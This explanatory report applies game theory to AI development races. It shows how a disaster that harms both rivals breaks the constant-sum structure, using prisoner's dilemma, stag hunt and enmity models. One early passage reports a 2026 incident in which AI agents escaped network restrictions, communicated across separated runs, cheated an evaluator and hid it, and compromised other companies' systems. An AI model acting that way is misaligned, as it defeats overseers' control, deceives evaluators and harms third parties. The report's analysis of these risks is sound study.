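# How shared catastrophic risk changes the game in AI development races

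## The race, the shared danger and the kinds of game

An AI race is a competition in which each developer, a firm or a state, gains by reaching some level of AI capability before its rivals. The firms named most often are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with one another and with Chinese developers. The governments of the United States and China stand behind the firms. People usually take the finishing line to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, though the argument depends little on the exact definition.

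A firm hopes that winning the race will bring customers, revenue and the money to build its next model. A state hopes to gain economic and military strength, or at least hopes that its adversary won't get there first. The prize is how much more a developer values winning the race safely than seeing its rival win it safely.

Much public argument about the AI race considers only the prize for winning. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chips to China, subject to a 25% fee, and critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong (2026), who consider the phrase "AI race" a misnomer, see this as another example of a zero-sum framing found everywhere in talk about AI, in which any gain for China must be a loss for America.

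### The danger

Loss of control is the danger that the racers might share. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) uses the term for cases where people cannot reliably steer, constrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

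All three occurred together in a real system in the summer of 2026. The Panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes what AI agents did in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, and the Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

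The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It found that some experts think human extinction is a plausible result, while others think such outcomes are implausible because AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. The report dates from February, before the OpenAI incident, and its account of what agents can do is already out of date, but experts still seem to disagree about the extreme cases.

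Who gets hurt matters most for the theory of races. From here on, "disaster" means a loss of human control over AI, or a comparable catastrophe, that harms both the winner and the loser of the race. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that many AI harms are instead externalised, meaning that they fall on people other than the developer. Two selfish rivals share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but not in avoiding a harm that falls only on bystanders.

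Would a real loss of control be a disaster in this sense? That is an assumption, and a large one. The incident of 2026 lends it a little support, since agents in one company's tests damaged another company's systems, and the Panel notes that AI failures can cross national borders as well. The UN Security Council took up the subject in September 2026, when, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported, heads of AI companies also appeared before it. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, went much further than the Panel had. The companies say they are locked in a race; Bengio called it a race "where everyone loses" and said that they could slow down if they chose. (Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so these sources are less independent of one another than they look.)

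### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. A payoff is meant to include everything the player cares about, which may include money, safety, prestige, and the fate of strangers.

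*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes a game in which two people each choose to be friendly or aggressive. The table below shows Myerson's payoffs, with the choices relabelled for two AI developers, A and B. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

If A expects B to hold back, A expects to get 50 by holding back and 40 by racing, so its best response, the action with the highest payoff for A given what B does, is to hold back. If A expects B to race, it expects to get 0 by holding back and 20 by racing, so its best response is to race. The same is true for B.

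A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria without randomising, one in which both players hold back and one in which both race. In a third, each player randomises and holds back with probability 2/3. If A believes that B will hold back with probability p, A expects a payoff of 50p from holding back and 40p + 20(1 − p) from racing. Holding back is therefore better for A only if A believes B is more than 2/3 likely to do the same.

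The equilibrium in which both sides race is worse for both, but it is stable. Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants play this game every day. On one island everybody expects friendliness, and on the other everybody expects aggression. The payoffs are identical and the people are equally rational, but anyone who acts friendly on the second island gets 0 instead of 20. To escape the bad equilibrium, people have to change what they expect of each other, which nobody can bring about alone.

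### Pure conflict and mixed motives

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. Two firms that care only about their shares of a fixed market are playing a constant-sum game, because the shares always add up to 100%. A zero-sum game is a constant-sum game in which the total is zero. Subtracting 50 percentage points from each firm's share makes the market game zero-sum without giving either firm a reason to act differently.

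Payoff numbers have no natural zero or unit, so adding the players' payoffs together can mislead. Suppose three outcomes give A payoffs of 10, 4 and 0, and give B payoffs of 0, 3 and 5. The sums are 10, 7 and 5, so the players seem to have something to gain jointly. But doubling B's numbers, which doesn't change B's preferences, makes every sum 10.

What survives this kind of rescaling is strict competition. A two-player game is strictly competitive if the players' preferences over all outcomes and gambles are exactly opposed. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, prove the link in very general form. When players can randomise and judge gambles by their expected payoff, a game is strictly competitive exactly when B's payoff is a falling straight-line function of A's:

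u_B = −α·u_A + β, with α > 0.

And that holds exactly when some rescaling makes the game zero-sum. (In the example just given, u_B = 5 − u_A/2.)

In a strictly competitive game, the players must have opposite preferences over gambles as well as over single outcomes. Suppose three outcomes pay A 10, 9 and 0, and pay B 0, 9 and 10. The two players rank the outcomes in opposite orders, but both would take the middle outcome, worth 9, over a coin toss between the other two, worth 5 on average. The game is therefore not strictly competitive.

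In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to a constant, so some outcomes can be better or worse for both players. The kind that matters here is what the economist Thomas Schelling called the mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) complained that game theory had worked out pure conflict in detail but had much less to offer on wars, strikes and negotiations, where the adversaries also depend on each other, "even if only in the avoidance of mutual disaster". He proposed treating the zero-sum game as a limiting case. The opposite limiting case is the game of pure coordination, in which the players win or lose together.

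Schelling illustrates the range of games with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide, without contact, whether to get off at the next station. The game is one of pure conflict if Holmes wins when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins when they get off at the same one. It is a coordination game if both win by picking the same station, whichever it is. It is a mixed game if both win by picking the same station, but Holmes gains more at one and Moriarty more at the other.

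He also shows the difference on a graph that plots each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff along each axis. In a game of pure conflict, all the points lie on a downward-sloping line. In a mixed game, at least one pair of points slopes down and at least one pair slopes up. A game is therefore no longer pure conflict if both players rank even one pair of outcomes the same way. In an AI race, the obvious candidate is any pair where one outcome is a disaster and the other isn't.

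Schelling argues that threats and promises have no effect in a zero-sum game. Any influence that one player has over the other must hurt one of them, and that player can block it by choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed result. Signals, commitments and expectations matter in a mixed-motive game because the rivals have something to negotiate about. This was not obvious even to specialists. In a later preface, Schelling recalls an arms control scholar who knew that conflict and common interest could coexist but had always thought they were separable, and had never grasped that a single conflict could itself be non-zero-sum.

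### Five small games

Much of the writing about AI races relies on a handful of games with two players and two actions. Call the actions holding back and racing. If the game is symmetric, four payoffs describe it completely, and they have traditional letters:

- T (temptation): I race, the rival holds back.
- R (reward): both hold back.
- P (punishment): both race.
- S (sucker's payoff): I hold back, the rival races.

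The order of the four letters determines which game it is.

| Game | Payoffs, best first | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other holds back (either way round) |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P, or R > S > T > P | Both hold back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race |

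Comparing R with T gives the best response to a rival who holds back, and comparing S with P gives the best response to a rival who races. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice in both cases, yet both players would prefer mutual restraint to the mutual racing that results. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, illustrates this with a defence minister who must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. If both states limit them, they keep rough parity. If only the rival does, the minister's state gains a decisive edge. If both accelerate, they end up in a dangerous arms race, but each is still better off than if it alone had stopped.

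The stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, differs only in that holding back is the best response to a rival who holds back. Myerson's game above is a stag hunt, with payoffs 50 > 40 > 20 > 0. In chicken, mutual racing is the worst result, so each player wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Chicken also has a randomised equilibrium, in which each player races some of the time and sometimes both do. Harmony, which Cobben and colleagues call "No Conflict", poses no problem, because holding back is best whatever the rival does. In deadlock, racing is always best and both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither would gain from a treaty to hold back.

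People disagree about which of these games fits the AI race, and describing the race in words rarely settles it. When Cobben and colleagues had a language model match AI risks from a public catalogue to six standard games, the risks that involved strategic interaction fitted an average of three games each. The games are also very simple, with two players who choose once and know all the payoffs, while the real race involves several firms in at least two countries, goes on for years, and includes a good deal of secrecy.

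Discussions of the AI race often confuse prisoner's dilemmas with zero-sum games, but the same race can't be both. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an advocate of racing: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The essay reads this as a prisoner's dilemma argument. Taken literally, though, "winner takes all" describes a contest over a fixed prize, which is a zero-sum game.

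In a zero-sum race with T = 1, S = −1 and R = P = 0, racing is still the best choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But each side gets the same payoff from mutual restraint as from mutual racing, so even a perfectly enforceable treaty to stop the race would gain them nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, R is greater than P for both players, so both would gain from such a treaty. A symmetric two-by-two game can be strictly competitive only if R equals P, and none of the five games in the table meets that condition.

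According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the discovery of the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation after the Second World War who were interested in how people play games that are not zero-sum. RAND also published *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that applies the model to AI. Anyone who accepts that model accepts that the rivals share an interest.

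However, rivals who share an interest may not act on it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players want the race to stop, but both still race. In a stag hunt, the common interest may be enough to stop them, provided each side trusts the other to see it. For AI races, the questions are therefore whether a disaster that both sides would suffer gives them a common interest, and whether that interest changes what they do.

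## Why a disaster that harms both sides breaks the constant sum

Suppose an AI race could end only in a safe victory for developer A or a safe victory for developer B. The race would then be strictly competitive, however large the prize. Each developer would care only about its chance of winning, and anything that raised A's chance would lower B's by the same amount, so no deal could make both better off. The developers can have a common interest only if the race could also end some other way, such as in a disaster that harms both.

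### Three outcomes

A and B each get a payoff of 1 if they win and 0 if the other wins. A disaster gives A a payoff of a and B a payoff of b.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B wins | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disaster | a | b | a + b |

Setting each side's payoff to 1 for its own victory and 0 for its rival's doesn't affect the analysis. Tewolde (2021) recalls in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes neither the best responses nor the Nash equilibria. These operations also don't change how the player ranks gambles.

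The unit on this scale is the prize, so a measures how far disaster lies above or below a safe defeat, counted in prizes. If A values its own win at 100, B's win at 40 and disaster at −200, the prize is 60, disaster is 240 worse than defeat, and a = −4. (If the prize were zero the scaling would fail, but then A wouldn't care who won.)

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the same three outcomes to model two states racing towards superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant domains. A state's payoff is 1 for a safe win and 1 − W for a safe loss, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A catastrophe gives both states −C. They call loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival.

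On the scale used here, the two sides' payoffs from disaster are a = b = −(C + 1 − W)/W. With W = 1 and C = 1, disaster is worth −1 to each side. With W = 0.5 and the same C, it is worth −3, because the same catastrophe weighs more against a smaller prize. C is a cost and so never negative, so a and b never rise above 0 in this model. The model therefore assumes from the start that the two sides share an interest in avoiding disaster.

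### The a + b = 1 test

For decades, game theorists relied on the rule that the payoffs in a strictly competitive game lie on a downward-sloping straight line, without a published proof. Khan and colleagues trace the rule to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, and Robert Aumann stated it explicitly in a survey thirty years later. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou complained of "much confusion in the literature" and gave two proofs in their 2009 paper *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*.

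For the race, it is enough to consider players who compare all lotteries over a list of outcomes. Any outcome X between A's best and worst is exactly as good for A as some lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If B's preferences are the exact reverse of A's, B must also be indifferent between X and that lottery, because any preference of B's would imply an opposite one of A's. The same p therefore fixes the place of X on both players' payoff scales, so B's payoff falls linearly as A's rises.

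Adler and colleagues had a harder problem, because players who randomise independently can't produce every lottery. In a game with two actions each, for instance, they can't put half the probability on each of two opposite corners of the table. Adler and colleagues rescale A's gains and B's losses so that both run from 0 to 1, then look at the cell where the gain and the loss differ most. Some mixture of play that includes A's best cell gives A the same gain as that cell, so it must also give B the same loss. The average difference between gain and loss over the mixture must therefore equal the maximum difference. But gain and loss agree at A's best cell, so the average must be below the maximum unless the maximum is zero. The maximum must therefore be zero, which means gains and losses agree everywhere.

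Applied to the race, the theorem leaves very little freedom. The two victories give the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the only straight line through both is

u_B = 1 − u_A.

Disaster lies on that line, and the race is therefore strictly competitive, only if a + b = 1. Adding the two sides' payoffs is legitimate here because the two victories have already fixed both payoff scales, although it can mislead in general.

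Now suppose that a + b is below 1, and that each side likes disaster less than its own win. Consider a lottery in which A wins safely with probability q and B wins safely otherwise. It is worth q to A and 1 − q to B, so both prefer it to disaster whenever

a < q < 1 − b.

Some probability q always satisfies this, because a is less than both 1 − b and 1, and 1 − b is more than 0. So the rivals could agree on a way of deciding the winner that both would prefer to a disaster.

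The width of the range depends on how bad the disaster is. If a = b = −4, as in the example above, both sides prefer the lottery to disaster at any q, including 0 and 1, because each would accept certain defeat to escape disaster. If a = b = 0, each side considers its rival's victory exactly as bad as disaster, which puts enmity at its maximum of 1. Even then, both sides prefer a lottery to disaster as long as it gives each of them some chance of winning.

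When a = b = 0.3, each side would rather see a disaster than its rival's victory. A therefore ranks the outcomes "A wins, disaster, B wins", and B ranks them in reverse, so no outcome is better for both sides than another. Yet both prefer a coin toss over who wins, worth 0.5 to each, to a disaster worth 0.3, so the race is still not strictly competitive.

The harm doesn't have to be equal either. If a = −1 and b = 0.5, B minds a disaster no more than a coin toss over who wins, while A dreads it. The sum is −0.5, and both prefer any lottery in which A's chance of winning is below one half. A has to offer B better odds, but a deal exists. For the sum to come to exactly 1, the losses of the side that fears disaster would have to be matched by the indifference or the hopes of the other, or both sides would have to rate disaster as highly as a coin toss. (A sum above 1 would not restore strict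 competition. With a = b = 0.6, both sides would prefer a disaster to a coin toss.)

The same test applies to every other way the race could end, such as a mutual pause, a treaty that divides the benefits, a ruinously expensive victory or a war. Each outcome has a pair of payoffs on the scale set by the two victories, and the race is strictly competitive only if every pair sums to 1. For instance, if a lasting pause were worth 0.6 to each side, both would prefer it to a coin toss over who wins, and the race would be a mixed-motive game even if a + b equaled 1.

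The rivals gain jointly from a pause only if it changes something besides the date of the race. If it merely postponed a perfectly safe race, with no loss to either side and the same odds, it would be worth q to A and 1 − q to B, which still sum to 1. The usual claim is that a pause lowers the chance of disaster.

### From outcomes to choices

A disaster that both sides dread gives them a reason to cooperate only if their choices affect how likely it is. Suppose disaster will strike with probability d whatever either side does. If the two payoffs sum to 1 without a disaster and are a and b with one, the expected payoffs always sum to (1 − d) + d(a + b). Since that sum is fixed, the rivals are still in a constant-sum contest over who wins if nothing goes wrong. Someone who thinks the pace of development has no effect on whether AI will be controllable can therefore fear a disaster very much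 and still see no reason for a treaty.

In the game that Abraham and colleagues published at RAND in 2025, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. This report calls these holding back and racing, but holding back doesn't mean stopping, since exactly one country will develop AGI in any case. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of F and the other receives L. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the country that holds back still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half.

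If either country races, both pay a cost c. It covers misuse and conflict between great powers as well as uncontrolled AI, and it is an average over what might happen, so c = 3 could stand for an added 3% risk of losing 100. The expected payoffs are:

- If both hold back, each gets 0.5F + 0.5L.
- If one races alone, it gets (1 − x)F + xL − c, and the slower country gets xF + (1 − x)L − c.
- If both race, each gets 0.5F + 0.5L − c.

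For illustration, let F = 10, L = 2 and x = 0.3. Before the shared harm from a disaster is subtracted, a country that races alone gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and its slower rival gets 4.4. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

With no shared cost (c = 0):

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 4.4, 7.6 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7.6, 4.4 | 6, 6 |

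The two payoffs in every cell sum to 12. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both race, each gets 6, the same as if both had held back.

With a small shared cost (c = 1):

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **Country 1 races** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

The payoffs still sum to 12 when both countries hold back, but they now sum to 10 in the other three cells. No rescaling can make this game zero-sum again, because both countries prefer 6 each to 5 each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both still race, because racing gives a country 6.6 rather than 6 if the other holds back, and 5 rather than 3.4 if the other races.

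With a larger shared cost (c = 3):

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

A country now gets only 4.6 by racing against one that holds back, so its best reply to restraint is restraint. Its best reply to racing is still to race, which gets it 3 rather than 1.4. The game has become a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

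The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when c rises above the gain from racing alone. Against a rival that holds back, racing raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and being first is worth 8 more than being second. The gain is therefore 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, or in general (0.5 − x)(F − L).

Any positive c breaks the constant sum and gives the two countries a common interest, because mutual restraint is then worth exactly c more to each of them than mutual racing. But mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if c exceeds 1.6, the full gain from racing while the other country holds back. If c is between 0 and 1.6, both countries would gain from a treaty, but both would be tempted to break it.

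The sum is no longer constant because c is missing from the cell where both countries hold back. If they lost c there too, every cell would sum to 12 − 2c and a treaty would again be worthless, even if c were enormous. The relevant danger is therefore the part that racing adds. Anyone arguing for slowing down has to show that hurried AGI is more dangerous than AGI built with more care, not just that AGI is dangerous.

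*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar switch with different payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other. It finds that cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

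### Room for a bargain, but no reason to stop alone

Because the disaster would harm both countries, they have something to bargain over. Suppose they could agree to hold back and to set country 1's chance of being first, q, perhaps by sharing computing power. Country 1 would then expect 2 + 8q and country 2 would expect 10 − 8q, while if both raced, each would expect 6 − c.

At c = 0, no value of q makes both countries better off than racing. At c = 1, any q between 3/8 and 5/8 does, and at c = 3, any q between 1/8 and 7/8 does. Once c is above 4, each country would rather accept certain second place in a careful race than an even chance of winning a reckless one. The countries still disagree about q, and that disagreement is zero-sum, but both prefer any q inside the range to racing.

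None of this gives either country a reason to hold back alone. If country 2 is racing, country 1 gets 6 − c by racing and 4.4 − c by holding back. Holding back loses it 1.6 whether c is 1, 3 or 1,000, because country 2 has already exposed both of them to the danger. Tewolde's account of payoff transformations also covers this case. Adding or subtracting the same amount in every outcome where the opponent takes a given action never changes a player's best response, and when country 2 races, c is subtracted from country 1's payoff whether country 1 races or holds back.

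The larger the shared cost c, the less confident country 1 needs to be that country 2 will hold back. Compared with racing, holding back gains country 1 c − 1.6 if country 2 also holds back and loses it 1.6 if country 2 races. Country 1 should therefore hold back if it believes the probability that country 2 will do so is above 1.6/c, which is about 53% when c = 3 and 10% when c = 16. When c is below 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and country 1 does better by racing even if it is certain that country 2 will hold back. Mutual restraint then requires enforcement or some other change to the payoffs, whereas in a stag hunt it requires only assurance that the other side will hold back.

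### What the matrix leaves out

Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications. The most important for this argument is probably their assumption that accelerating adds risk. They say that the strategies may change if it doesn't. Without that added risk there is no c, and the game is constant-sum again. They also assume that coming first is better than coming second. If coming second were better, because the follower could easily learn from the leader's work, neither country would want to race.

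The bleak result about stopping alone also depends on one racing country being enough to impose the full cost. Abraham and colleagues point out that two racing countries might be more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second racer added more than 1.6 to the shared cost, holding back would be the best reply even to a racing rival.

The RAND matrix also subtracts c from both countries' payoffs when one races but the careful one wins, which seems too harsh if the danger lies in the winning system. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability 15%, and a winner that paused causes none. If the RAND example subtracted c only when a racing country won, the payoff from holding back against a racing rival would be 4.4 − 0.7c, because the careful country would win 30% of the time and both would avoid the disaster. The payoff from racing would still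 be 6 − c. A selfish country would therefore do better to hold back whenever c was above about 5.3, even if its rival kept racing. This makes the claim that a shared danger never justifies restraint by one side alone much less secure than the claim that it creates a common interest.

Other items on the list concern who plays and what they want. The real race has more than two players, and they don't all move at once. One country may gain more from being first, or may be better able to shift the risks onto others. Abraham and colleagues also treat the benefits of building AGI and of spreading its use as one, although the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about adopting them widely. Changes like these can move the switching point or produce a different game, but they don't restore the constant sum unless they happen to cancel in every cell.

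Finally, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs about the risk, and know that they do. Suppose instead that country 1 believes c is 3, country 2 believes it is 1, and each knows what the other believes. By its own estimate, country 2 does better by racing whatever country 1 does, so it races. Country 1 knows this, so it races too. Country 2's lower estimate of the danger is enough to keep both countries racing, even though each thinks it would be better off if neither raced, country 1 by 3 and country 2 by 1.

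## Payoff assumptions that would restore strict competition

Some assumptions about payoffs would make the race strictly competitive again, even with a possible disaster. On the scale used so far, each developer values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at 0, while disaster is worth a to developer A and b to developer B. Disaster therefore lowers their combined payoff by 1 − a − b. The race is constant-sum only if this loss is zero, which is the a + b = 1 test, or if neither developer's actions affect d, the probability of disaster.

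### Disaster as a draw

In chess, a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so the two players' scores always add up to 1. A race would be strictly competitive in the same way if both developers valued a disaster like a draw, halfway between winning and losing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) values a team's own win at 1, disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as disaster. The paper mentions that teams could hate each other enough to prefer disaster to a rival's victory, but it leaves enmities above 1 out of its model of how much safety teams give up to win.

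If either side wins safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, so the payoffs sum to 2 − e. In a disaster they sum to 0. The totals match only at e = 2. The game is then zero-sum, with winning worth 1, losing −1 and disaster 0.

| Enmity (e) | Rival's safe win | Coin toss over who wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
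| 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |

At an enmity of 1, which may sound like total hostility, both sides would still rather decide the winner by coin toss than have a disaster. At 1.5, each would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but they still share an interest in avoiding disaster. Above 2, the game is mixed-motive again, but the rivals now share an interest in causing a disaster because both prefer it to the coin toss.

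The coin toss assumes even odds. A side with probability q of winning values a safe race at 1 − e(1 − q), which is negative if q is below 1 − 1/e. With an enmity of e = 1.5, a developer that thinks its chance of winning is below one in three would prefer a disaster to a safe race. A deal is still possible, but the leader has to offer the laggard better odds or some other concession. No developer has this preference when enmity is 1 or less.

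If the two sides have different enmities, the race is strictly competitive only if 1/e_A + 1/e_B = 1, for example when e_A = 3 and e_B = 1.5. If either side's enmity is 1 or lower, no enmity on the other side can satisfy the equation, however high. Strict competition therefore requires each side to prefer disaster to its rival's victory.

For its enmity to reach 2, a developer would have to value disaster at least as highly as the midpoint between victory and defeat. Enmity is the prize divided by how much worse disaster is than the developer's own win. A developer that values its own win at 100, its rival's at 40 and disaster at −200 has an enmity of 60/300 = 0.2. To reach 2 with the same prize, it would have to value disaster at 70. It might value an accident that set both sides back a few years that highly, but it could value human extinction that highly only if it considered defeat far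 worse than extinction.

For firms, preferring catastrophe to a rival's victory seems absurd, since the staff and shareholders of the firm that comes second lose money and standing but keep their lives. For states it is less absurd, because defeat might mean subjugation. People who said "better dead than red" during the Cold War were claiming an enmity above 1, meaning that they considered the other side's victory worse than catastrophe. The slogan doesn't show whether their enmity was above 2, which would mean preferring catastrophe even to a coin toss over which system would rule the world.

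### A danger that nobody can change

Most people who call the AI race zero-sum probably leave disaster off the list of outcomes rather than counting it as a draw. This amounts to setting d at zero. Their race is constant-sum because the players' choices don't affect the chance of disaster, which is also true of the race as seen by a fatalist, who thinks disaster is likely whatever anyone does.

Strict competition requires that no choice open to the two rivals, including research, testing and containment, would make a disaster more or less likely. Believing that the speed of development makes no difference isn't enough, because if sharing safety techniques would lower d, rivals racing at full speed would still have something to trade.

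The assumption that racing adds no risk is hard to believe literally, but a weaker version can have much the same effect. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and disaster is worth −4 to each side, so that disaster lowers their combined payoff from 1 to −8. If racing raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 11%, mutual restraint gains the two sides 0.09 of a prize in total, or 0.045 each. If each side loses more than that to inspections and delay, a treaty isn't worth having. If racing instead adds ten percentage points, the gain is 0.45 of a prize each. The race is exactly constant-sum only if the added risk is zero, but it can be close enough for practical purposes over a range of low estimates.

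### Damage that falls on one side

Suppose A loses control of its AI and the damage stays inside A's borders. If A ends up no worse off than after an ordinary defeat, and B ends up as well off as after a victory, then a = 0 and b = 1. These payoffs sum to 1 and are the same as when B wins the race.

But ruin is usually worse than losing a race. If a = −3 and b = 1, the sum is −2. B is indifferent between winning safely and winning through A's ruin, but A would concede the race to avoid ruin. For the race to be strictly competitive, B would have to be malicious enough to value A's ruin at 4, which is three prizes more than its own safe victory.

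Whether a developer wants its rival to be safe depends on who an accident would harm. Suppose A values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and B is going to finish first with a system that has a 30% chance of escaping control. If the damage would fall only on B, coming second is worth 0.3 to A, because A wins whenever B fails. If the disaster would harm both and is worth −3 to A, coming second is worth −0.9. So when an accident would harm only the developer that causes it, A has no reason to pay for B's safety, but it has more reason to be careful itself and let B go first.

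Anyone who regards a rival's loss of control as the rival's own problem is assuming that the harm would fall only on the rival. The incident of summer 2026 is weak evidence against that. The case is different if an AI obeys the winner and harms the loser, because nobody has lost control and the harm is already part of the prize.

### Purely relative payoffs

A developer may care about its lead more than about how well it does. Suppose each side's payoff is its own result minus k times its rival's:

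v_A = u_A − k·u_B and v_B = u_B − k·u_A.

These sum to (1 − k)(u_A + u_B). If some outcomes are jointly better than others, the sum is constant only at k = 1, where each side cares about nothing but the difference between them. (If the two sides use different weights, the weights have to multiply to 1.)

The table shows what happens to the RAND game with a shared cost of 3 as k rises.

| Weight on rival's result (k) | Both hold back | I race alone | Both race | I hold back alone | Game |
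|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | −0.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | −3.2 | Zero-sum |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | 2.92 | −0.6 | −4.12 | Deadlock |

The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once k passes about 0.3, long before the common interest disappears. With a shared cost c, the switch happens at k = (c − 1.6)/(c + 1.6), so at c = 16 the game remains a stag hunt until k reaches about 0.82. A moderate concern for relative position therefore makes restraint harder to sustain but not worthless. At k = 1 the shared cost cancels, however large it is, because a disaster that harms both sides equally leaves the difference between their payoffs at zero. The disaster then counts as a draw, and enmity is exactly 2.

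International relations scholars argued for years over how much states care about relative payoffs. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) describes the two camps. Neoliberal institutionalists assume that states focus mainly on their own absolute gains, so they stress the prospects for cooperation. Structural realists assume that states care largely about relative gains, so they stress conflict.

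The realist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states with no government above them must distrust one another, and will refuse or abandon a profitable arrangement if they expect their partners to gain more. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) restates Grieco's payoff formula, in which a state's utility is its own payoff minus k times the gap between the two payoffs (its partner's payoff minus its own).

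This resembles the formula above but behaves differently. When the two sides' utilities are added together, the gap terms cancel, and the total is the same as if neither side cared about the gap. A loss that hits both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged, so each side's utility falls by the full loss. In the RAND example, mutual restraint is still worth 3 more to each country than mutual racing, however large k is. Grieco's k is equivalent to a weight of k/(1 + k) on the rival's result, which is always below 1. Concern about the gap makes his states harder to bring to an agreement, but it never makes their game over a shared danger zero-sum.

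Lieshout finds that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco intended. Suppose a state expects 25 units from an arrangement that will bring its partner 60. It would stay out if it simply refused whenever its partner gained more. But under the formula with k = 0.7, it joins because its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens if the state refuses. Even a state that hates to see an ally gain far more will join an alliance if a common enemy would otherwise certainly destroy it, and an AI beyond anyone's control would be such an enemy.

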